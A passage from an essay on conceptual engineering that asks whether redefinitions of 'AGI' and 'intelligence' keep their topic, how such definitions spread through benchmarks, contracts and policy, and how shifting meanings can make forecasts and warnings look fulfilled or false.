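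The objection is a good reason not to rely on a general concept alone, but officials still need one to cover dangers nobody has listed. That concept doesn't have to be called "AGI". A regulation could refer to systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, or to training runs above a certain size. A company whose model met the description would have new duties but no "AGI" label to publicize.

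## Whether a redesigned concept is still about the same thing

A regulation that never mentions "AGI" can't change what "AGI" means, but most of the other proposals keep an old word and give it a new meaning. Suppose a father wonders whether machines will ever be as intelligent as his daughter, and a researcher answers with a measure of how efficiently machines acquire skills. The measure may be excellent, but the father could fairly ask whether it answers his question. Philosophers call this the problem of topic continuity.

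### Strawson's objection

In 1963, P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that redesigning a concept changes the subject. Carnap called his method of making concepts more exact "explication", and one of his examples was "fish", a word people once used for sea creatures in general. Biologists did better with a narrower concept, because much more follows from knowing that an animal is a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills than from knowing that it lives in the sea.

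According to Thomasson's *Conceptual engineering* (2021), Strawson accepted that this method might make an idea more suitable for science, but thought it did not help with philosophical problems about everyday concepts. For example, someone may worry that nobody acts freely if physical causes determine everything we do. A philosopher could define a free act as one that nobody forces on the agent, and then show that most acts are free. The worry would remain, because it is about physical causes and not about being forced by someone.

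Cappelen extends the objection to everyone who gives an old word a new meaning. If the objection is as strong as he thinks, the conceptual engineer offers only "the illusion of an answer", because the original question used the word's old meaning.

A new account of something doesn't always change the subject, though. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, point out that physicists changed their views about the atom enormously in the early twentieth century and were still talking about atoms. A physicist who gave up atoms to study bird migration would have changed the topic. It is less clear whether the view Socrates discusses in Plato's *Republic*, that justice means treating friends well and enemies badly, is a strange view of justice or a theory of something else. It is often similarly unclear whether a definition of intelligence describes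 intelligence or something else.

### Doing the same job

One reply is that a concept stays the same if it keeps its function. Haslanger's method suggests this, since she starts from what people need a concept for. Prinzing's *The Revisionist's Rubric* (2018) argues that the objection fails whenever the original concept survives the change, and function is a natural candidate for what has to survive. Thomasson compares words to artifacts such as forks, which people make for a purpose and use according to shared rules. A fork with longer prongs is still a fork. Similarly, the biologists' "fish" still groups animals so that people can draw conclusions about them, and does so better than the old concept did.

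It is hard to say what a concept's function is. If the function of "fish" is to help people talk about animals, "mammal" has it too, and if it is to pick out exactly the things people used to call fish, any change to what the word covers would lose it. Thomasson suggests looking for something people can do better with a word than without it, and that explains why they kept using it. This rules out the trivial answers, but she warns that one word may have many functions, so a redesign can keep some and lose others. A shared function also isn't always enough to make a new concept a version of the old one, since cars took over most of the work of horses but aren't improved horses.

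The reply still gives a usable test. The test is to describe what people did with the old concept, in enough detail that some other concepts would fail, and then check whether people can do the same with the new one.

### Saying the same thing

In his chapter for Burgess and colleagues, Cappelen replies that topics are coarser than meanings. Suppose two teachers say "Jill is smart", one comparing her with her class and the other with the whole country. Their words have slightly different meanings in context, but we can truthfully report that both said Jill is smart. Cappelen thinks the same holds over time. The word "family" may now cover households it once left out, but people who used it before and after the change were talking about families.

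Cappelen treats sameness of topic as basic and doesn't try to define it, which makes it hard to say how much change is too much. If a reformer proposed that "justice" should mean shoes, a reporter who went by the word alone could say that she and Plato both discussed justice. Cappelen can rule this out because he requires the two meanings to be "relevantly similar". But people who object to a redefinition usually think the meanings are not similar enough, so the requirement restates the dispute. Showing that some topic survives isn't enough either, because topics can be as broad as we like. McPherson and Plunkett therefore ask whether the topic of the particular word survives.

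One can apply Cappelen's idea by taking a sentence that people used before and after the change and asking whether a fair reporter who knew both meanings would say that the two speakers had said the same thing or contradicted each other.

### What kind of thing it is

In *Kinds of Kinds*, Sawyer thinks the answer depends on what the word refers to. Her first example is Al Capone, who was a criminal because he ordered murders, carried concealed weapons and didn't pay his taxes, and because people had passed laws that made those acts crimes. In 1824 rough sleeping became a crime throughout the United Kingdom, and in 1982 it stopped being one in Scotland. Each change altered who counted as a criminal, but the word still referred to the same social category.

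An atom is hydrogen because it has one proton, and people can't change that by agreeing on a new definition. Sawyer thinks the same is true of philosophical subjects such as causation and knowledge. For things like these, a new definition either describes the old subject more accurately or introduces a new subject under the old name. A social category can change and remain the same category, but only if the explanations and predictions that mattered before the change still hold after it.

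Suppose a pupil wrote in 1990 that there were nine planets, including Pluto. If astronomers changed the meaning of "planet" in 2006, the pupil was right at the time. Sawyer suggests that we can instead see the new definition as the result of a discovery, even though astronomers adopted it by a vote. In that case the pupil was wrong, even though the answer was accepted in 1990.

The test is whether people could change what a concept covers by agreement, as they can with "crime". If so, a redefined concept may still be about the same thing. Otherwise, the engineer needs evidence that her definition describes what people were already talking about. The test is hard to apply to "intelligence" because people disagree about whether it is a natural trait, a philosophical subject, or a label that schools and employers give out.

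### Admitting the change

Chalmers often accepts the charge of changing the subject. An engineer who has found an interesting new subject can give it a new name and admit the change. He and Andy Clark once argued that an imagined man, Otto, who keeps his memories in a notebook, believes what he has written there even when he isn't looking at it. They could have called this "e-belief" and argued only that it explains people's behaviour as ordinary belief does. They kept the word "belief" partly because it already had a central role in explaining what people do.

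In earlier work on verbal disputes, Chalmers suggested that philosophers could label several concepts freedom₁, freedom₂ and so on, say what each is good for, and stop arguing about which of them is really freedom. Cappelen objects that someone still has to decide which concepts belong on the list. The property of being one of Cappelen's eyes, for example, doesn't belong there, and we know this only because we compare each candidate with ordinary freedom.

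A new name also leaves the old question unanswered. Belleri (2021) distinguishes inquiries that permit a change of meaning from those that don't, and thinks this removes much of the objection's force. Biologists who wanted to explain how animals live were free to change the meaning of "fish". But a person worried about free will hasn't agreed to a change of meaning, and giving the redesigned concept a new name won't resolve that worry.

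There are also cases where the aim is to break continuity. McPherson and Plunkett give the example of a group reclaiming a slur. On some theories, contempt is part of the slur's meaning, so the change is worthwhile partly because it doesn't preserve the old meaning.

Chalmers's answer suggests replacing the old word with a new one and checking whether the proposal loses anything important. If it doesn't, the redesigned concept need not be about the same thing as the old one. If the proposal is no longer interesting, the engineer was relying on the old word and has to show that she is entitled to use it.

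### The tests on three cases

Each test compares a new concept with an old one, so applying the tests to "AGI" requires knowing what the term first meant. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), an account from one of the people who coined the term, describes its origin. By 2001 several AI researchers thought the field had given up its original aim of building machines with the general mental abilities of people. In their view, it was instead solving one problem at a time, with programmers supplying most of the intelligence. They decided to write a book about returning to that aim, and in 2002 Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss chose "Artificial General Intelligence" as its title. They used the term for adaptive and at least partly autonomous systems with the general mental abilities typical of humans.

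The performance-based definition in the table is the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy and better-than-human results at most paid work.

| | Turing's imitation game | Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old question | Can machines think? | How intelligent is this system? | Does this machine have the general abilities of a person? |
| Does it do the same job? | Partly | Mostly, for research | Partly |
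| Would we report the speakers as discussing the same thing? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could people change what counts by agreement? | No, so the game can only be evidence of thinking | No, if intelligence is a real trait | In a contract, but not for the machine's abilities |
| Does it keep its interest under a new name? | Yes | Yes | Yes for economists, less so for advertisers |

People use "thinks" partly to judge whom they can reason with, and a machine that did well in the imitation game would probably be worth reasoning with. They also use it to decide who has an inner life that deserves consideration, and Turing's game helps much less with that. A reporter could still say that Descartes denied that machines can think and that a modern admirer of Turing asserts it. Turing gave the game its own name and said he was replacing the question, so his proposal does well on Chalmers's test whether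 or not it kept the original topic.

Chollet's concept can still be used to predict how well someone will cope with something new, as "intelligence" always has been, but no longer to give credit for what a person can already do. According to *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), his definition descends from one by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Chollet's definition is a large change from the everyday word, but within that research tradition it looks more like a refinement.

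The tests give the most conflicting results for OpenAI's definition. It keeps the idea of breadth, and its autonomy requirement fits the 2002 meaning fairly well. But a developer could in principle satisfy it by preparing a system separately for thousands of kinds of paid work. The system's success would then depend on its developers' ingenuity, which the people who coined "AGI" were trying to avoid. Yet almost any reporter would say that OpenAI and the book's contributors both wanted to build AGI.

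Every case in the table passes Cappelen's test. The test detects gross changes, such as using "justice" for shoes, but it is too lenient for a decision about money or safety. The function test is more useful here because it shows which parts of the old concept are missing.

McPherson and Plunkett can explain why the tests disagree. They think people care about several kinds of continuity. People want to understand each other, have real disputes instead of verbal ones, and report what others said. They also want to keep talking about whatever mattered to earlier users, and they want the conclusions they usually draw from a word to remain sound. How much each of these matters depends on the interests of the people in the conversation, so the same redefinition can preserve the topic for one group but not for another.

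None of the four tests directly covers the conclusions people draw from a term, which matter a great deal for "AGI". An investor who hears that a company has built AGI may infer that the system can learn any office job, and a security official may infer that it could act without supervision. Neither conclusion follows if the definition requires only a high score on many separate tasks. Anyone who redefines the term should therefore list what listeners are likely to infer from it and check which of those inferences would still hold.

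If people's interests decide whether a redesigned concept is still about the same thing, a company that wants to claim the term could insist that keeping the word is all the continuity that matters. McPherson and Plunkett consider similar bad actors and reply that continuity is only one reason for or against a redefinition, so winning that argument doesn't make a bad proposal good. This is true, but it does little to help someone who has already signed a contract that uses the word.

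### Continuity with what?

The table took the 2002 meaning as the old concept of AGI partly for convenience. Few people who use the term today have read the book, and the people who coined it have since defined it in different ways. Goertzel and Pennachin described a machine with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Legg co-wrote "Levels of AGI", which requires neither feelings nor independent action.

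Tracing "AGI" further back turns up an ambition but no definition. The researchers in 2002 wanted to return to the original vision of AI, which dates from the 1950s. But the proposal that launched the field was meant to secure funding, and Nguyen notes that it contains no attempt to define intelligence. The name "artificial intelligence" was chosen as a practical alternative to labels such as "automata studies" and "complex information processing".

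Another possibility is that the rival definitions share a core. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) compares several of them and finds one recurring claim, that general intelligence is the ability to achieve a variety of goals. It also interprets most of the definitions as assuming an agent that acts. The claim about goals is the most promising candidate for a common subject, and it explains why researchers who disagree about AGI can still follow each other's work. But crows and large companies also fit that claim, and the definitions differ again once they specify how many goals a system must achieve and how well. Chen and colleagues would also reject the assumption about agency, since they think a machine that only answers questions can be generally intelligent.

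This affects Cappelen's reply more than the others. He thinks people should often keep an old word because it connects them with earlier conversations. Someone who coined a new word for "terrorism", for example, would probably lose touch with everyone already discussing it. This is a good reason to keep a word when the earlier conversations were mostly about one thing. But conversations about "AGI" may have had different subjects from the start, so keeping the word can make them look more connected than they are. "AGI" also has no ordinary meaning to compare the rival concepts with, as "freedom" does.

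A new definition of AGI can break continuity even if the public never shared one meaning, because particular people meant particular things when they made forecasts, signed contracts or gave warnings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) shows how much those meanings vary. Many expert surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Other forecasts concern AI that transforms the economy, or a system that matches people in ten mental abilities. Each of these meanings is clear enough that a new definition could depart from it. Since AGI has no single meaning to preserve, a new definition should be compared with the meaning it replaces in a particular claim.

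### When a claim outlives its meaning

Loss of continuity does the most harm when someone makes a claim under one meaning and others declare it fulfilled under another. An early example is Turing's 1950 prediction that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had convinced a third of the judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. But the program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so the judges could blame its odd answers on his age or his English. The announcement kept Turing's time limit and roughly his percentage, but it no longer compared the machine with a typical adult, as Turing had.

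The same can easily happen with forecasts of AGI. Suppose a 2016 survey asked experts when machines would be able to do most human professions, and a company now announces AGI because its system beats educated adults on many tests. A newspaper could report that AGI had come decades earlier than the experts expected. That report could be wrong, because the event they were asked about might not have happened. The experts would look too cautious because the meaning of "AGI" had changed.

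Promises can fail in the same way. If the reports about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft are correct, Microsoft was waiting for AI that could make a certain profit, while people who had read OpenAI's charter were waiting for AI that could do most paid work.

The error tends to be more dangerous when it concerns warnings. Writers such as Aguirre warn that people could lose control of a system that is autonomous, general and as capable as an expert. If someone else announces that AGI has arrived but means only a system that does well in examinations, some people will see that no disaster followed and conclude that the warning was false, although the system it described may not exist yet. Critics can also make the opposite error by citing an accident with a narrow program as proof that the dangers of AGI have begun.

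### Refinements and moved goalposts

Not every change of definition is like this. Until 20 May 2019, a kilogram was the mass of a particular metal cylinder kept near Paris. Since then, scientists have defined it by giving the Planck constant an exact value, which they chose so that no shop or factory would notice the difference. A merchant who had promised in 2018 to deliver ten kilograms of rice still owed the same amount. Sawyer regards units of measurement as conventions, so by her test, too, people were entitled to make the change.

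A definition of AGI can't be refined as neatly as the kilogram's, because nobody agrees on what the term covers now. But some of what made the change to the kilogram legitimate can be copied. The scientists announced the change in advance, and their reason for it didn't depend on who would gain. Afterwards, promises made in kilograms still required the same amounts. ARC Prize met this last condition in March 2026, when it replaced its puzzles with games. The new test was much harder, but ARC Prize gave it a new version number, so a score from 2025 still means what it did. If it had called both tests "ARC-AGI", readers might have thought that the best models had got worse.

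"Levels of AGI" is a less clear case. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note, it says in advance that its definition may change if researchers learn to measure things they can't measure now. That reason is unrelated to any company's results, and announcing a possible change early is better than changing the definition without warning. But if a contract referred to "Levels of AGI", the people who signed it wouldn't know which later version applied. In Belleri's terms, a change of meaning is permissible in research, but in a contract only if both sides agree to it. The contract should give the date of the version it uses.

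People usually complain about moved goalposts when the standard rises. Nguyen describes how the standard for "intelligence" shifted as systems succeeded at tasks that had been hard for them. This can happen in two quite different ways, and Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind about chess is an example of the better one. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be a program of general intelligence. In 1996, after the chess computer Deep Blue had won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He admitted that his earlier view was wrong, but he was still asking the same question about thought.

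In the other case, the critic never admits a mistake. She says a machine would have to write a good essay to be intelligent, and when one does, she says essays were never what she meant. If she had treated essays only as evidence of intelligence, she could reasonably say they had turned out to be poor evidence, as Hofstadter did about chess. She would then need to explain how the machine wrote one without being intelligent. If she had treated writing good essays as part of what intelligence is, she has changed the subject, and her new standard doesn't make her earlier claim about machines true.

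The same rule applies to someone who lowers the standard. A person who predicted in 2020 that by 2026 machines would learn any job as quickly as people can decide that this was the wrong thing to care about and adopt a definition that today's systems meet. That may be a good decision, but the person still has to say whether the original prediction about learning came true.

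## Getting people to use the new meaning

A new definition of "AGI" is only a proposal until other people start using the term that way. Chalmers thinks philosophers design and evaluate concepts all the time, but that implementing them is much harder. He divides implementation into three steps. The engineer has to use the word in the new way herself, which is already not trivial, and then get other people to do so. Finally, the word's meaning has to change to match the new use, and if semantic externalism is right, this could fail even after everyone has adopted that use.

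Chalmers has occasionally got other philosophers to use phrases his way, mostly technical terms in small academic communities, but he says such attempts fail much more often than they succeed. Landes (2025), in *Conceptual Engineering Should be Empirical*, thinks conceptual engineers in general have struggled to spread their concepts among the people they designed them for, and that they would do much better with empirical data and methods.

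The philosopher Max Deutsch argues that conceptual engineers face a dilemma. They don't know how to change what an existing word means, and although they can easily stipulate a meaning for a new word, doing so achieves about as much as deciding to call a five-legged desk chair a "brollop". Eklund (2024), in *Conceptual engineering and conceptual innovation*, replies that a new term can achieve more by leading philosophers to ask a better question than the traditional one. He also distinguishes using a concept from talking about it. Philosophers can debate whether Haslanger's concept of woman is a good one without classifying anyone by it, and some conceptual engineers are mainly interested in that debate. Most people who redefine "AGI" want others to use their definition. For example, a definition written for a contract or a safety rule has failed if nobody uses it to decide anything.

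### Who controls what a word means?

Semantic externalists hold that what a word means depends partly on facts outside the minds of the people who use it. Tyler Burge imagined a patient who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The patient is wrong, because doctors use "arthritis" only for diseases of the joints, and the word means the same thing when he uses it. Saul Kripke held that a name gets its reference from an original act of naming, and that later speakers inherit that reference. Hilary Putnam argued that "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying structure as the liquid in our lakes and rivers, even when the speaker knows no chemistry.

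Koch (2018), in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*, reconstructs the resulting worry as an argument:

1. Externalism is true of many words, including those that conceptual engineers typically want to change.
2. If externalism is true of a word, changing its meaning is not within our control.
3. If changing a word's meaning is not within our control, conceptual engineering can't be applied to that word.
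4. So conceptual engineering can't be applied to many words, including those its practitioners care about most.

The argument for the second premise is that if an act of naming fixed a word's reference long ago, changing the reference seems to require changing the past. Philosophers can persuade their colleagues, but this changes only what the colleagues believe and intend.

Cappelen accepts the first two premises. On his view, every speaker of a language could believe that a word applies to something, want it to apply and be disposed to use it that way, and still all be wrong. He thinks the processes that change meanings are mostly too complicated for anyone to understand, let alone control. But he rejects the third premise and says people will and should keep trying to improve their words. Koch argues that this advice doesn't fit with a lack of control over meanings. Cappelen could answer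 that people reasonably campaign for peace without controlling whether it comes, though campaigners usually think they have at least some influence.

The challenge looks weaker for "AGI" than for "water". Somebody could have fixed the reference of "water" by pointing at a lake, but in 2002 nobody could point at an artificial general intelligence, so the people who coined the term had to describe what they meant. Later speakers can replace that description if enough of them agree on another. The externalist has a stronger case with "intelligence", because people have applied the word to each other for centuries. If one hidden trait explains most of those uses, the word may refer to that trait whatever Chollet or Coelho Mollo proposes, and their definitions would be right or wrong about it. Burge's kind of externalism is harder to apply here, because it isn't clear whether the relevant experts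 on intelligence are psychologists, AI researchers or teachers.

### Is changing use enough?

Chalmers replies that conceptual engineers can do the most important work by changing how people use a word. If they change its use widely enough, the meaning will usually change too, and if it doesn't, this may not matter much. Suppose everyone used "marriage" as if it covered same-sex couples, but because of some historical link the word still referred only to unions between men and women. Same-sex couples would have the same standing and rights as if the meaning had changed.

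Thomasson summarises related replies by other philosophers. Jared Riggs argues that externalist meaning can't be what conceptual engineers care about changing. Mark Pinder thinks they can work mostly with speaker-meaning, which is what a particular person means by a word rather than what the word means in the language. A lawyer who writes "in this agreement, AGI means..." relies on speaker-meaning and doesn't need a theory of reference.

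Chalmers mentions Koch as having made a related point, but Koch thinks that conceptual engineering does require meanings to change, and he rejects the second premise instead. Individuals lack what he calls individual immediate control, the ability to change a word's meaning at will. But a community may be able to change it gradually, through collective long-range control, and he thinks the causal theories of Kripke and Putnam allow this. He compares this to the ethics of climate change, where no one can cool the planet by not driving tomorrow, yet it makes sense to say that people ought to act together over decades.

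How much this disagreement matters depends on what people use the word for. The rights that come with marriage follow from how officials use "marriage", whereas people use "intelligent" to make predictions. If everyone agreed to call a chatbot intelligent while the word still referred to a trait the chatbot lacked, they would all be saying something false. But the harm would come from their mistaken expectations, such as that the chatbot could cope with an unfamiliar job, and a good definition would have to prevent those expectations on any theory of meaning. So Chalmers's reply seems right for most purposes. The clearest exception is an old contract, whose meaning shouldn't change when people later use the word differently.

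### Changing the expectations behind a word

Thomasson thinks Cappelen's externalism is itself a proposal for how to use the word "meaning", and an unhelpful one. People ordinarily think they know what "desk" means and admit they don't know what "muniment" means. When a four-year-old asks for toast and then complains that it is toasted, an adult can correct her without researching the history of the word. Thomasson suggests treating meanings as norms for using words. Changing a meaning then involves changing a social norm, something social scientists have studied. Christian Nimtz proposed the same approach in *Engineering concepts by engineering social norms* (2021).

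Thomasson relies on work by Cristina Bicchieri and Hugo Mercier, who say that a social norm rests on two expectations. People expect others to behave in a certain way, and they expect others to think everyone should behave that way and perhaps to punish those who don't. Someone who breaks a norm of language may be misunderstood, be embarrassed by a correction or have an article rejected. Persuading people one at a time may therefore not work. If nine out of ten researchers privately preferred a new definition of AGI but each expected the others to object, all nine might keep using the old one. To switch, they would also have to learn that the others agreed.

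According to Bicchieri and Mercier, a new norm is more likely to catch on if it isn't too far from the old one and people have a workable alternative to switch to. They discuss three ways of bringing about the change: public argument, government orders and trendsetters. Cappelen gives an example that seems to show how little governments can do. The US Supreme Court counts corporations as persons, but ordinary speakers still don't. Thomasson replies that this was too big a change to a common word. The court did create a technical legal meaning, and with it new rights for corporations.

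Her comparison of two terms from the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses shows when an official meaning spreads further. The manual's definition of "depression" still competes with the everyday meaning, and people often say "clinical depression" to make clear which they mean. "Bipolar disorder" had no competing everyday meaning, so its official meaning spread. "Intelligence" is like "depression", so psychologists or AI researchers who redefine it can expect to control only their own technical use. "AGI" began like "bipolar disorder", as a technical term with no competing everyday meaning, but its technical definitions now compete with each other.

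Words also catch on more easily when people can work out what they mean. Thomasson's example is "homophobia", which is formed in a familiar way and whose ending suggests that the problem lies with the person who has the aversion. The word helped change attitudes. "Artificial general intelligence" is also easy to roughly understand, which has probably helped it spread, but people who think they already understand the term have little reason to look up its definition.

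People who accept a definition may still not reason with it. *Conceptual control* draws on research into how people process words with several senses, and finds that they don't fully control stereotypical enrichment, in which they fill in what they hear with typical features. A newspaper reader might agree that AGI means a machine that matches an educated adult on a set of mental tests, and then picture a machine with plans of its own. The paper suggests that conceptual engineers use empirical methods to work around such gaps in control. For AGI, they could test a definition on readers before publishing it.

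Neufeld (2024), in *Engineering Social Concepts*, argues that a new definition won't remove a stereotype while people's surroundings stay the same. According to the leading psychological accounts of concepts, the parts of a concept that produce stereotypes reflect statistical patterns in those surroundings. If this is right, a gentler concept of intelligence will be hard to establish in schools, where pupils may hear that intelligence isn't fixed and still see the same children in the top set every year. The AI that people encounter is changing quickly, so their associations with "intelligent machine" will probably change whether or not anyone engineers them.

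*Conceptual economics contra conceptual engineering* (2026) argues that the problem of implementation rests on a mistaken picture of how concepts change. People constantly create, reproduce, contest and police concepts, and a philosopher who proposes a new one is taking part in this work, not designing from outside. This fits the disputes over AGI, where nearly everyone who offers a definition is a researcher, an investor or a campaigner with some use for it. But the practical problem remains, because participants still want to know which proposals others will take up. Chalmers's first step, using the word in the new way oneself, already makes the engineer a participant.

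### What spreads in machine learning

Conceptual engineers who want to change how a word is used may have different aims. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, distinguishes several, including introducing new theoretical vocabulary, revising a technical term, bringing about a widespread change from the armchair, and changing how people speak through a social movement. The technical aims involve far fewer people. Chalmers guessed in 2018 that about fifty people in the world worked on conceptual engineering, so a speaker at the right conference could address many of them at once. He thought even that speaker's chances of changing how they used a word weren't great.

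In *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning* (forthcoming in *Synthese*), Grote and Huang think concepts are easier to change in machine learning than in ordinary language, because a few influential papers or a new textbook definition can be enough. They give two main conditions for a redesigned concept to spread in the field. It has to be similar enough to the old one to apply to roughly the same things, and researchers must be able to operationalize it, that is, turn it into something they can compute or test.

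The concept of fairness illustrates the second condition. Some philosophers hold that a decision system is fair only if it applies the same threshold to every group. On this view, a bank's system is unfair if it requires an 80% chance of repayment from one group of applicants and 70% from another. The program often doesn't state its threshold, but statisticians have developed tests that infer it from the system's decisions, so researchers could adopt this concept of fairness.

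They have much more trouble with intersectional fairness, which protects people who belong to several groups at once, such as Black Muslim women. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 groups, so a dataset of 10,000 people has fewer than ten people per group on average, too few for most statistical tests. One proposal makes the concept easier to adopt by requiring only a minimum standard for every group, which researchers can test with small samples. Grote and Huang point out that a system could meet this standard and still treat groups very differently.

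Computability therefore doesn't make a concept good, and requiring it can favour a worse one. Grote and Huang warn that a simple statistical measure can displace the richer idea of justice it came from. They also grant that a concept nobody can implement may still be valuable, because it shows the limits of what mathematics can represent. Coelho Mollo's account of intelligence, with its deliberately vague threshold, would probably spread slowly among machine learning researchers for reasons that have little to do with whether he is right.

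Some concepts spread because researchers need them to explain something. In machine learning, "regularization" used to mean techniques that stop a model from fitting the quirks of its training data. Then researchers found that large neural networks often do well on new data without any such technique. The old concept was too narrow to explain this, so they began to speak of "implicit regularization", the hypothesis that ordinary training already favours simpler solutions.

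A computable concept can also spread beyond the field. Grote and Huang's example is differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Two numbers, ε and δ, set the limit. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including your data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Companies and governments increasingly use the concept, partly because the numbers let them negotiate how much protection to require. No definition of AGI gives officials a guarantee like this, although a limit on computing does give them one number to argue about.

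### How a benchmark carries a definition

*Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) describes two stages between a concept and a measurement. The first is to choose a conception that suits the context by asking what makes the concept valuable there. The second is to identify the conception's main attributes, weight them and combine them into a metric. In Chollet's case, the concept is general intelligence, the conception is skill-acquisition efficiency, and ARC-AGI-3 supplies the metric.

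A benchmark packages the metric with a set of tasks, so other people can use it without going through these stages themselves. A developer downloads the games, gets a score, changes the system to improve the score, and publishes the result beside everyone else's. She has spent months working towards Chollet's idea of intelligence, even if she has never read his paper. Benchmarks could spread concepts outside AI research in the same way. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists prominent ones in fields including meteorology, medicine, law and sociology.

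Grote and Huang say that Chollet's conception of general intelligence has spread widely in machine learning and beyond because of his benchmark and the million-dollar competition based on it. This is the best example of conceptual engineering succeeding with "intelligence". It is also puzzling given their first condition, since Chollet's definition is far from the everyday meaning of the word. His definition may be similar enough to what AI researchers had in mind, or a good test may make up for a lack of similarity.

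But Grote and Huang give no figures for how many researchers accept Chollet's definition, and the popularity of a competition doesn't show this, because a team can enter for the prize or to advertise its model while believing that intelligence is something else. The name "ARC-AGI" also reaches people who don't know the definition behind it. When The Next Web called a score on the benchmark "OpenAI's AGI number", readers would have needed to know about Chollet's paper to see that the number concerned learning efficiency and not, for instance, paid work.

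Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give greenwashing as an example of a badly justified choice of metric, since companies publicise the environmental measures on which they do well and keep quiet about the others. They also show that the choice can do harm even when everyone is honest. In one set of simulations, which compared two metrics derived from the concept of fairness, a bank that approved loans at equal rates for two groups sometimes harmed the poorer group by lending to people who couldn't repay. Requiring equal false positive rates avoided this.

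Benchmarks also limit which concepts can spread. People have to design the tasks and understand the answers, so Grote and Huang doubt that researchers can test intelligence without relying on human standards. If they are right, a species-neutral concept like Coelho Mollo's will tend to become human-centered once someone builds a benchmark for it.

### Pluto

Astronomers had several advantages when they redefined "planet" in 2006. The International Astronomical Union already had the authority to name objects in space. The change was small, since eight of the nine planets kept their status, and the union created a new category, "dwarf planet", for Pluto. This kind of change meets Bicchieri and Mercier's two conditions for a new norm. Textbooks and museums soon began teaching that there are eight planets.

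Even so, not everyone accepted it. Only a few hundred of the union's thousands of members had voted, and some planetary scientists, who classify worlds by geology instead of orbit, kept calling Pluto a planet. In 2009 the Senate of Illinois, where Pluto's discoverer was born, passed a resolution restoring its status as a planet. The resolution had no effect on astronomy, but it shows that an official body can decide what schools teach without everyone adopting its usage. Even people who give the official answer may not accept it. A quiz contestant may say there are eight planets to win the point and still think of Pluto as a planet.

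Anyone redefining "AGI" would have fewer advantages than astronomers had when they redefined "planet". No organisation has the authority over the term that astronomers gave the International Astronomical Union, and there is no accepted list of cases that a new definition could mostly preserve. AI companies can also gain or lose money depending on the definition. But the public would have less to unlearn, because people didn't memorise a definition of AGI at school as they did the nine planets.

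### Finding out what the public means

Chollet's competition, differential privacy and the vote on Pluto are evidence about experts and institutions, not about what the public takes "AGI" or "intelligence" to mean. Counting how often people use the words wouldn't measure that either.

Opinion polls can be misleading about whether the meaning of "AGI" has changed. Suppose 30% of people in a survey say AGI exists, and a year later 60% do. People may have learned that AI systems have improved, or they may have started to use the word more loosely. Researchers could tell these apart by giving people the same description of an imaginary machine in both years, for example one that passes every school exam but can't learn a new job. If 20% call this machine AGI both times, the survey result probably changed because people's beliefs about real systems did. If the figure rises from 20% to 50%, much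 of the change comes from people using the word more loosely.

A similar method would test whether people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, as Tesler's quip suggests. Researchers could ask people how much intelligence it takes to write a good essay, show half of them an essay by a machine, and ask everyone again. If the rating fell only among those who had seen the machine's essay, that would be evidence of shifting standards. It would be useful to compare them with people shown an essay by a child, who might also decide that essays are easier than they had thought.

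People may be able to repeat a new definition without having learned the redesigned concept. Given the findings in *Conceptual control*, researchers should test for learning by teaching people that "AGI" means a high score on a set of mental tests, waiting a week, and asking whether an AGI would be able to run a company unsupervised. Someone who answers "of course" has kept the old concept, or at least its stereotype. Experiments like these would take little effort compared with the trouble that a misunderstood definition can cause, and Landes wants conceptual engineers to do this kind of work.

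### "Super intelligence"

In September 2026 the US government began giving official prominence to "super intelligence", a term that until then had been used mostly by researchers and campaigners. The White House announced a "super intelligence" dialogue with China on 25 September, after President Trump's summit with President Xi, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the American account, both sides agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

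A government can value another government's use of a word without using the word itself. In Eklund's terms, China talked about the concept without employing it. The Chinese government may have wanted to be polite without accepting an American description of the subject of the talks, or it may just have preferred the more familiar term.

The term spread fast within the US government. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and on 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". That made three official uses in ten days. The press was more cautious. An Associated Press headline described the accord as a promise to "self-police" AI development, and CBS News wrote of an "AI safety channel" with China. Axios and Gizmodo used "super intelligence" in their headlines, but in quotation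 marks, which is how journalists usually mention a term without adopting it. A few headlines from the first days can't show whether the term will last. Counting uses with and without quotation marks over several months would be a better test.

If the term "superintelligence" does spread, its meaning may change. The Future of Life Institute reserves it for AI far more capable than any human, but the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at companies that already sell AI. People who hear the term mainly through the accord could reasonably conclude that it means whatever those companies are building now. If they then read the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, they might think the institute wants governments to ban today's chatbots.

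The two governments plan another exchange by November. If they issue separate statements, each can keep its own name for the talks, but in a joint statement they would have to choose one name or use both.

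## Who gets to decide

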